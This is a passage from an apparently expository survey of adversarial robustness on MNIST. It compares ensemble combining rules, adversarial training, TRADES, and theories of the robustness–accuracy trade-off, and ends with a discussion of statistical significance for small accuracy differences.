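A majority vote gives 4, by two to one. Averaging the probabilities gives 9, because C assigns it such a high probability. If each network votes for its two most probable digits, 4 and 9 tie with three votes each. A rule that requires unanimity gives no answer.

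Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, measured how much such rules matter. They trained 14 networks on MNIST, each on images that had undergone a different reversible transformation: a shift, a flip or a rotation. To classify an image, the ensemble transforms it in all 14 ways, passes each version to the matching network, and applies one of five rules:

- Random defence (RD) returns the answer of one network chosen at random.
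- Majority voting (MV) returns the label that most networks choose.
- Top-two majority voting (T2MV) takes the two most probable labels from each network and returns the one that appears most often.
- Average probability (AVEP) averages the networks' probabilities and returns the highest.
- Average logits (AVEL) does the same with the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

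Liao and colleagues tested on 5,000 images and used the other half of the test set to decide when to stop training. They also designed two adaptive attacks. The first runs PGD at ε = 0.3 on a single member and relies on the resulting images to fool the rest; the table shows results for the most damaging choice of member. The second combines the changes that fool each of the 14 networks and keeps the ℓ2 norm of the total change to about 30% of the image's.

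| Rule | Clean accuracy | Errors in 5,000 | PGD on one member | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD | 99.36% | 32 | 24.08% | 17.41% |
| MV | 99.70% | 15 | 16.74% | 16.65% |
| T2MV | 96.48% | 176 | 11.76% | 38.36% |
| AVEP | 99.68% | 16 | 15.38% | 16.97% |
| AVEL | 99.68% | 16 | 10.54% | 19.23% |

This comparison has no undefended baseline, and the random member is the nearest substitute. Majority voting had 0.34 points higher clean accuracy than the random member, and top-two voting had 2.88 points lower. Both voting rules used the same networks and images, so the 3.22-point gap between them comes entirely from the rule.

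Top-two voting probably fails because it counts each network's second choice as much as its first, however unlikely the second is. A network that assigns 99.9% probability to 4 must still vote for another digit. If all 14 networks rank 4 first and 9 second, each digit gets 14 votes, and the answer depends on how the software breaks ties. Networks trained on differently transformed images should have more varied second choices, and top-two voting did improve as Liao and colleagues added them. Its clean accuracy reached 99.30% with 56 more networks, trained on irreversible transformations such as compression and added noise. Majority voting stayed at 99.70%.

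Top-two voting's 38.36% accuracy under the combined attack probably reflects the attack's design rather than a gain in robustness that makes up for the lost clean accuracy. The attack stops targeting a network as soon as that network's first choice is wrong, when the correct digit may well still be its second choice. An attack designed against top-two voting would continue until the correct digit was no longer in the top two. Under PGD on one member, top-two voting already did worse than majority voting.

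The gap between the voting rules is larger on Fashion-MNIST, at 6.26 points. With the same 14 transformations, majority voting had 93.16% clean accuracy and top-two voting had 86.90%.

### SWEEN and CEAR

A comparison from June 2026 shows a combining rule changing clean accuracy by several points on MNIST itself. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, study ensembles with proven robustness, based on randomised smoothing. This is a vote over many copies of an image, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added. If the winning label's probability under the noise is at least P, and P is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

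R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise the classifier abstains. More noise can prove a larger R, but it also makes the digits harder to read.

SWEEN, a method from 2020, applies smoothing to a weighted ensemble. CEAR also uses five networks, and trains each on noisy images with the softened probabilities of a "teacher" network in place of ordinary labels. Sadig and colleagues tried three rules for combining the five: majority voting, an average that gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy, and the geometric median. The geometric median is the list of probabilities q with the smallest total distance to the networks' lists pᵢ:

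q = argmin Σ ‖q − pᵢ‖₂

Unlike an average, it hardly moves if one network's output is far from the rest. In the example of the badly written 4, it is the same as the output of A and B, so the answer is 4 despite C's confidence.

The cleanest test of the rule is the share of unaltered images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining. These are the results for CEAR when all five networks trained with the same level of noise, next to one smoothed network and SWEEN:

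| Noise, σ | One network | SWEEN | CEAR, majority vote | CEAR, weighted average | CEAR, geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 96% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 87% | 88% | 83% | 87% | 91% |

At low noise, the rules for combining networks differ by at most a point, which rounding could partly explain. At σ = 1, where the digits are hardly readable, majority voting is 8 points worse than the geometric median and 4 points worse than a single network. Majority voting discards each network's confidence, which may matter more when most outputs are uncertain.

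No single rule for combining the networks gave the highest clean accuracy in every setting. When each network was trained with a different level of noise, the weighted average reached 91% at σ = 1, compared with 88% for the geometric median and 87% for majority voting.

Sadig and colleagues also list each method's clean accuracy alongside its results under attack: 99.12% for one network, 99.16% for SWEEN, 99.10% for CEAR with the geometric median and 98.29% for CEAR with the weighted average. The weighted average may not have caused the 0.81-point drop between the two CEAR versions, because the networks in the weighted-average version were also trained with varied noise. Between the same two versions, the attack success rate fell from 50.13% to 44.60% at ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞ but rose from 9.07% to 10.60% at ε = 1 in ℓ2. The attacks targeted one member at a time, so an attack on the whole ensemble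 might succeed more often in both cases.

### Many weak defences

He et al. (2017) tested whether combining weak defences produces a much stronger one. They tried three combinations: an early version of the feature-squeezing detector, a set of three separate attack detectors, and an ensemble of specialists, in which each network handles a subset of the digits that classifiers tend to confuse and a further network handles all ten. An attacker who knew about the defence could fool every combination with small changes to the image, so combining the defences added little robustness. Errors on ordinary images can still add up, because each detector adds its own false alarms.

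Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, argue that such combinations were too small and too uniform. Their framework uses 72 transformations on MNIST and assigns one network to each. The transformations include the shifts and rotations that Liao and colleagues used, along with noise, compression and many filters. The framework combines the networks with the same rules, and Liao and colleagues wrote their study to test this design.

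An ensemble of this kind has an idealised upper bound, which counts an image as correct if any one of the 72 networks labels it correctly. No real ensemble can reach that bound reliably, because a combining rule can't always identify which network is right. An experiment by Meng and colleagues shows that the gap can be large. They replaced the neural networks with 71 linear classifiers, and under the strongest version of one attack only six of these kept an accuracy of 90% or more. The idealised bound must therefore be at least 90%, but they found majority voting ineffective, since the other 65 classifiers could outvote the six.

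Meng and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 99.01% for the undefended network. They then count errors only on images that this network labels correctly, which hides any gain in clean accuracy. Liao and colleagues' ensemble of 70 networks, drawn from the same list of transformations, better indicates the effect of ensembling. Its clean accuracy was 99.70% with majority voting and 99.71% with averaged logits.

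Weak members reduced an ensemble's clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset than MNIST. Adding 56 networks with irreversible transformations, which destroy part of the image, lowered the clean accuracy of majority voting from 93.16% to 92.75%. The same addition did not change clean accuracy on MNIST, presumably because a digit remains legible after most of these transformations.

The larger number of networks also added little robustness. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, *ATHENA*'s best ensembles had slightly lower error rates on MNIST than adversarial training, but the PGD attacks used budgets of 0.11 or less. Liao and colleagues tested majority voting on PGD examples computed at ε = 0.3 against an ordinary network outside the ensemble. Fourteen networks had 33.24% accuracy with reversible transformations and 50.81% with irreversible ones, while 56 networks with irreversible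 transformations had 48.92%.

Meng and colleagues point out that attacking all 72 networks is slow, taking about 610 seconds per MNIST image, and that the altered images are easy to spot. With an added detector, their ensemble succeeded on more than 90% of attacked images at every attack strength they tried, counting a detected attack as a success. This figure leaves out false alarms on ordinary digits.

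### Refusing to answer

The buffer-zone defence (BUZz) of Mahmood and colleagues pairs several networks with simple image transformations. It returns a label only if the networks agree, and otherwise abstains. Images on which they disagree form a "buffer zone" between the classes. To turn one label into another, an attacker has to move an image across the whole zone, which takes a larger change than crossing a single boundary.

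A single network can also create a buffer zone by abstaining when its highest probability is below a threshold. Mahmood and colleagues found that this gave only limited protection on Fashion-MNIST, even with a threshold of 0.99. Using networks with different structures was not enough either, so BUZz adds the transformations.

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, BUZz lost 11 to 18 points of clean accuracy and kept the attack success rate below about 11%, counting refusals to classify attacked images as successful defences. Mahmood and colleagues judge this trade-off with a combined measure, δ. The attacker had the whole training set and could submit any number of images, but saw only the returned labels, not the networks' weights.

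This loss is of a different kind from the losses of other ensembles, because unanimity turns the advantage of averaging around. Under an average, one network's error can disappear among the correct answers of the others. Under a unanimity rule, one network's error is enough to lose the image. If the members have error rates e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, the clean accuracy of a unanimous ensemble must lie between

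1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) and 1 − max eᵢ

so it can never exceed the accuracy of the worst member. Five networks with 1% error each, a typical figure for MNIST, would have between 95% and 99%. With 8% error each, which is closer to Fashion-MNIST, the range is 60% to 92%. A strict rule can therefore look cheap on MNIST and be very expensive elsewhere.

An ensemble's place in this range depends on its diversity. Meng and colleagues measure diversity as the number of images that the least accurate member gets right, minus the number that all members get right. On unaltered images, this is exactly how many fewer images a unanimous ensemble gets right than its least accurate member. Differences between networks therefore reduce the accuracy of a unanimous ensemble, even though they improve the accuracy of one that averages its members' outputs.

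## Is some loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Filters and reconstructions may lower clean accuracy because they damage the image. To find out whether robustness itself lowers clean accuracy, researchers mostly study adversarial training, which does not alter the test image and has remained effective against new attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy by between 0.02 and 1.94 points, depending on the network and the details of training. Most of the loss on MNIST is therefore avoidable, but it is still unclear whether this is true for photographs.

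### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the network weights, θ, that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to image x, y is the correct label, and E is the average over images. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Neither has an exact solution for a neural network, so training approximates them in turn:

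1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the network as it now stands.

Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

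This objective has no separate term for clean accuracy. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the attacker's options, so a very low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss on clean images too. But if the network cannot resist the attack on some image, labelling the unaltered version correctly does not reduce the worst-case loss, so clean accuracy can fall on such images.

### What adversarial training costs

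Mądry and colleagues' method lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST and 7.9 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model was also much less robust, with 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 89.3% for the MNIST model.

More recent results are similar. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on MNIST by 0.65 points and raised accuracy under 50 steps of PGD from 0.29% to 93.86%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 83.46% to 73.87%, and accuracy under PGD reached only 36.09%.

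The same CIFAR-10 test shows that some of the loss was unnecessary. The paper's own method attacks only the 30% of images in each batch for which the network's output changes most when they are cropped, flipped or otherwise mildly altered. It reached 76.75% clean accuracy and 37.85% under PGD, better than full adversarial training on both measures. But the ordinary network was weak for CIFAR-10, so a better-tuned setup might show a smaller improvement.

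Resisting several kinds of attack lowers clean accuracy more than resisting one. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained MNIST networks against changes of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2.0 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels). Their method combines all three measures in a single attack. At each step, it tries one move suited to each measure and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

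| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 3.7% |
| All three attacks on each image | 99.1% | 34.9% |
| The most damaging of the three | 98.6% | 42.1% |
| Single combined attack | 98.3% | 58.4% |

Clean accuracy never rises as robustness increases down the table. Training with the combined attack instead of the ℓ∞ attack lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and raised accuracy under all attacks by 54.7 points. Maini and colleagues do not list an undefended baseline, so the full γ is unknown. They also ran the attacks on only the first 1,000 test images, which are easier than average.

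### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Training against weak attacks can raise clean accuracy. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) used attacks of a single gradient step. The undefended MNIST network had 99.09% clean accuracy. Training with steps measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ raised this to 99.16%, 99.28% and 99.33%, or 7 to 24 more test images classified correctly. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 90.79% to between 91.04% and 91.36%.

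The likely reason is that slightly altered images act as extra training data and make the network less likely to memorise the originals. But the protection was modest. The best retrained network correctly classified only 79.96% of 1,203 adversarial examples made for the undefended network, and it had not yet been tested against an attack designed for it.

Single-step training can also fail when the budget is large. Mądry and colleagues found that networks could overfit to the narrow range of images that FGSM produces. Those networks did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD.

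*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured how the loss of clean accuracy on MNIST changes with the attack budget. The researchers trained some networks only on attacked images and others on an equal mix of attacked and unaltered images. The undefended network had 99.31% clean accuracy.

| ε | Clean, attacked images only | γ (points) | Under attack | Clean, equal mix | γ (points) | Under attack |
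|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.36% | −0.05 | 95.05% | 99.43% | −0.12 | 95.29% |
| 0.2 | 98.99% | 0.32 | 92.86% | 99.22% | 0.09 | 90.79% |
| 0.3 | 97.37% | 1.94 | 89.92% | 99.17% | 0.14 | 89.51% |

A small perturbation budget causes no loss of clean accuracy, and the loss grows with the budget. At ε = 0.3, however, most of the loss came from the choice of training images, since adding unaltered images recovered 1.80 of the 1.94 points lost and lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.41 points. The trade-off was much less favourable on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 grey levels, where the same change raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%.

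The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. As they added more images, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. They concluded that a shortage of data could not fully explain the loss, and looked for a cause that would remain with unlimited data.

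### The argument that the loss is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that some features are useful for classification but easy for an attacker to manipulate. They prove this for an invented task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

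If p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the sign of one weak feature matches the class only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.2 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the weak features look like those of the other class. Their average then gives the right class only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign.

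It might seem that a classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. To see why it can't, treat the weak average as always right before the attack and always wrong after it. Before the attack, the strong feature and the weak average disagree on 5% of inputs, and the weak average is right. After the attack, they disagree on 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. A disagreement looks the same in both cases, so the classifier needs one policy for both:

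| Share of disagreements decided by the weak features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 76% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each additional point of clean accuracy costs 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem states the general limit. If ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

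δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. It applies to every classifier, regardless of the amount of training data or the size of the network.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training used only the strongly related ones. Ordinary training on a few strongly related pixels gave more robustness than adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. The size of the loss is unclear, because they list 70.05% clean accuracy and 74.65% accuracy under attack for the adversarially trained classifier. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so at least one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

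Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give a starker example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

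### Making the exchange adjustable

Zhang and colleagues also designed a training method, TRADES, that lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts by splitting the robust error into two parts:

1 − r = (1 − p_d) + p_d·α

The first part is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The second, called the boundary error, is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

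L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original image, and f(x′) is its output for an altered one. The first term penalises wrong outputs on original images. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs, whether or not they are correct. Increasing the weight 1/λ makes the network's outputs more stable but limits how closely they can fit the labels.

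Zhang and colleagues varied this weight on both datasets, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10:

| Weight, 1/λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 99.29% | 95.45% | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Between the lowest and highest weights, accuracy under attack on MNIST rose about 18 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. The trade-off gets worse as the weight rises. Increasing it from 2 to 5 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 3.50 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 2.42. Robey (2024) reports the same kind of trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a different adjustable method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

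At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues used a larger network, with four convolutional layers instead of two. Its clean accuracy was 99.50% with ordinary training, 99.36% with Mądry and colleagues' method and 99.48% with TRADES. TRADES therefore lowered clean accuracy by 0.02 points, or two test images, and the network trained with it kept 95.60% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD. Better attacks might lower this robust accuracy by several points, as they did for Mądry and colleagues' network, but they would not change the clean accuracy.

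Training only on attacked images at the same budget lowered clean accuracy by 0.4, 0.65 and 1.94 points in the three tests that used Mądry and colleagues' smaller design. The loss varied so much between these similar experiments that it is very unlikely to be a fixed property of the digits.

### The argument that the loss is avoidable

Yang and colleagues argue that robustness need not lower clean accuracy on standard image datasets, because images of different classes are far enough apart. Their proof assumes that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and uses a classifier that picks the class containing the image closest to its input. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct. This classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for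 any budget below r.

On MNIST, the measured separation of 0.737 between training images of different digits makes r about 0.37, which is more than the usual budget of 0.3. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of a different digit is larger still, at 0.812. (Yang and colleagues themselves used a budget of 0.1, which leaves an even wider margin.)

This does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, because the classes in their artificial dataset overlap. The weak features are drawn from normal distributions, which can produce any value, so the same weak features can come from either class, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. The theorem also requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the stripes touch, so there is no gap between the classes.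 Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on real images comes from current training methods.

They acknowledge that they could measure only the images in the datasets, while the proof is about every image that a class could produce. Closer pairs may exist, although they are apparently too rare to show up in the test sets.

### Why a classifier that exists may be hard to learn

The ideal classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof is defined using every possible image of each digit. A real one has only 60,000 training images, and the measured separation does not guarantee that these are enough. Suppose a test image is 0.812 from the nearest training image of a different digit, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest training image. An attack at ε = 0.3 can bring the wrong digit as close as 0.512 and push the right one 0.3 further away. The correct label is then guaranteed only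 if some training image of the right digit is within 0.212 of the original test image in every pixel. Two people's 4s will almost always differ by more than that in some pixel along the edge of a stroke.

An ℓ∞ distance of 0.737 also means only that at least one pixel differs by that much. It may be a different pixel for every pair of images, so the separation does not give a network a simple rule to learn.

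Network size is another obstacle. To resist an attack, a network has to assign the correct label to the whole region around each image, which may require a much more complicated decision boundary than labelling the images alone. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with networks of increasing size, starting with one that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a further layer. Small networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD at ε = 0.3, they gave every image the same label.

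The training loss helps explain the collapse. If a network gives the correct digit a probability of 1% under attack, its loss on that image is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. If it instead gives every digit 10%, whatever the image, its loss is only 2.3. A network too small to resist the attack can therefore reduce its worst-case loss by giving the same prediction for every image, even though a robust and accurate classifier exists.

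Yang and colleagues' own experiments show a milder version of this. They trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with a budget of 0.1:

| Training | Smaller network, clean | Under PGD | Larger network, clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.20% | 59.83% | 99.51% | 86.01% |
| Adversarial training | 99.31% | 97.21% | 99.48% | 98.03% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 97.54% | 93.68% | 99.59% | 98.73% |

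With the same TRADES setting, γ was 1.66 points on the smaller network and −0.08 on the larger one. The smaller network also misclassified 2.5% of its training images, so it lacked the capacity to fit them under such a strong penalty. The larger network had the best accuracy in the table both on clean images and under attack, with no sign of a trade-off.

On CIFAR-10 the main difficulty was generalisation. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of unaltered training images but only 83.51% of unaltered test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. The network was therefore large enough to fit the training images robustly.

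Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, reduced the loss of clean accuracy. It switches off random parts of the network during training, and Yang and colleagues added it to several robust methods. On photographed house numbers, one method's clean accuracy rose from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy improved by only 0.2 to 1.7 points, and a gap of more than 7 points remained.

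*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues' finding that the loss grew as they added images is consistent with this. It shows that ordinary training gained more from the extra images, but not that adversarial training had enough of them.

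Tsipras and colleagues' explanation can also be partly right where the classes are separate. They point out that current networks may rely on fragile features even if a perfect robust classifier exists. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on those features, and clean accuracy falls unless the network finds others to replace them. A sufficiently large network evidently can do this on MNIST, but nobody has yet shown that one can on photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, and published robust models for photographs still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

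### Theory from 2026

Recent theoretical work continues both lines of argument but often defines robustness differently. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that if a model's robustness is below one half, higher accuracy on unaltered inputs leads to lower accuracy on perturbed ones, and concludes that more training cannot make up for a poor choice of model.

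A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a perturbation leaves 40% of a classifier's answers unchanged and reverses the rest, regardless of whether they were right. A classifier that is right on 90% of clean inputs is then right on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of perturbed ones, while one that is right on all clean inputs is right on only 40%. The less accurate classifier does better on perturbed inputs because the perturbation corrects some of its mistakes. Robust accuracy, r, does not count these corrections. On r, the two classifiers score 36% and 40%, so the more accurate one is also more robust, and the example gives no reason to expect a trade-off between clean accuracy and r.

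*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) is closer to Tsipras and colleagues' argument. It attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, correlations that help in the training setting but fail when conditions change. Discouraging shortcuts makes a model more robust but often less accurate in the training setting. The paper proposes favouring features that cause the label, since these remain useful in new conditions, and judging models by their accuracy under such changes. This would not restore the accuracy lost in the training setting. The argument also concerns changed environments, so it does not directly predict what happens when an attacker alters pixels.

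## When is a small difference in MNIST accuracy real?

A difference in accuracy is real if it would persist on new digits and, for defences that involve training, on newly trained networks. In the feature-squeezing experiment, the 1-bit filter lowered clean accuracy from 99.43% to 99.33%, a net change of ten test images. Whether this loss is real depends on how many individual predictions changed, which the two percentages don't show.

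### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose that the test images are a random sample of digits and that a classifier labels each one correctly with probability a. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of a single score is

a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a)

The variance of the average of n independent scores is a(1 − a)/n, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

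√(a(1 − a)/n)

For an accuracy of 99.43% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.9943 × 0.0057 / 10,000) = 0.00075, or about 0.075 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 99.28% to 99.58%, which includes the filtered network's 99.33%.

The images are not fully independent, however. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the MNIST digits to the original NIST collection and found that only 48 people wrote the second half of the test set. A network that misreads one person's 7 may also misread that person's next 7, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives. The effect is probably small, because these digits are very clean and cause few errors.

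This tracing also contradicts LeCun and colleagues' statement that the first 5,000 test images are easier. According to Yadav and Bottou, high-school students wrote the digits in the first half of the test set and Census Bureau employees wrote those in the second. If so, the first 100 or 1,000 images are harder than average, and tests on only those images are more likely to understate accuracy than to overstate it.

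### Two classifiers tested on the same images

Both accuracies were measured on the same 10,000 images, so their difference depends only on the images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Both classifiers tend to misclassify badly written digits, and these shared errors cancel out. A loss of 0.10 points can therefore be meaningful, though it would mean little if the accuracies came from separate sets of 10,000 images, because the standard error of their difference would then be about 0.11 points.

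McNemar's test uses just those images. Let b be the number that the defence makes newly wrong and c the number that it makes newly right. If the defence has no real effect on accuracy, each changed image is equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(b + c), which gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A difference is usually considered statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends this test over one that treats the two accuracies as independent.

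The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few answers change. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) gives a minimum of 25 changed answers, below which the exact coin-toss probabilities are safer. Here are three ways to lose a net ten images:

| Newly wrong, b | Newly right, c | z | Exact probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
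| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 67 | 57 | 0.9 | 42% |

The loss of accuracy is 0.10 points in every row, but only the first row is good evidence that the defence made the classifier worse. The first row shows what would happen if the filtered network repeated all 57 of the unfiltered network's errors and added ten, and the last row what would happen if none of its 67 errors were on the same images as those 57. The published accuracies are compatible with both, so they can't show whether the 1-bit filter really reduces accuracy.

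Some losses are significant however much the two models' errors overlap. The 3×3 median filter raised the number of errors from 57 to 105. Even with no shared errors, z would be 48/√162, or 3.8. For a baseline with 57 errors, any net loss of about 23 images or more is significant regardless of overlap. A net loss of fewer than six images can never be significant under the exact test. For losses of 6 to 22 images, or 0.06 to 0.22 percentage points, readers need b and c to determine significance.

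Papers should therefore publish both counts. They take up almost no space, and readers can use them to estimate the standard error of the difference as √(b + c)/n. With 20 images newly wrong and 10 newly right, the drop in clean accuracy is 0.10 ± 0.11 points at 95% confidence. With 10 newly wrong and none newly right, it is 0.10 ± 0.06 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly recommends that comparisons of two language models report the difference between them with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores.

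A defence may reduce accuracy even if the test finds no significant difference. If a defence causes 20 new errors and corrects 10 old ones on average, on test sets of this size, the test will detect the loss only about 45% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which the chance of detecting a real improvement is 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000. Small tests also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only unusually large measured differences reach statistical significance.

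Testing many defences creates the opposite problem, because some differences will pass the significance test by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A result of ten images newly wrong and none newly right would then remain significant with up to 25 comparisons. Yadav and Bottou's example, with 40 changes one way and 10 the other, would remain significant with more than 4,500.

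### Whether the difference holds on new digits

The original MNIST test set had 60,000 images, of which 50,000 were never released. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing images and tested a range of classifiers on them to check how MNIST results carry over to new digits. Error rates were consistently a little higher than on the usual test set. One small convolutional network's error rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and a larger one's from 0.37% to 0.53%.

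These increases are larger than many of the drops in clean accuracy reported for defences, so a published accuracy of 99.4% may overstate performance on new digits. Comparisons between classifiers were much more reliable, with almost the same ranking on the usual test set as on the new images. The measured drop in accuracy from a defence should therefore be more reliable than either of the accuracies used to calculate it.

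Very small differences could still reverse. The network VGG-11 made 37 errors on the usual test set and ResNet-18 made 41, but on the 50,000 new images VGG-11 had a slightly higher error rate, at 0.53% against 0.51%.

### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular networks, so it can show whether a filter lowers the accuracy of one existing network. But adversarial training produces a new network, which would differ slightly on a second run because the starting weights and the order of the training images are random. Researchers control this randomness with a number called the seed. To find out whether the method lowers accuracy, they need to train several networks with different seeds, both with and without the defence.

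Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Mean accuracy was 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The natural spread is probably wider, because they stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% on the test set. Other recent results are of the same order:

- *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.13 points for networks built from logical operations, with the larger values for the smaller networks.
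- *QShield* reports 99.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for five ordinary convolutional networks.

With a standard deviation of 0.057 points between runs, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 0.081 points. A loss of 0.10 points from one run of each method could easily be chance. Averaging five runs of each reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.036 points, and a loss of 0.10 would then be unlikely to be chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.1 points, five runs of each are not enough to distinguish that loss from chance.

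Most of this variation probably comes from borderline images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points in test accuracy. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so the seeds that scored well had not produced better networks.

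The errors behaved almost like independent coin tosses, with a different bias for each image. If image i is misread in a share eᵢ of runs, the variance of accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

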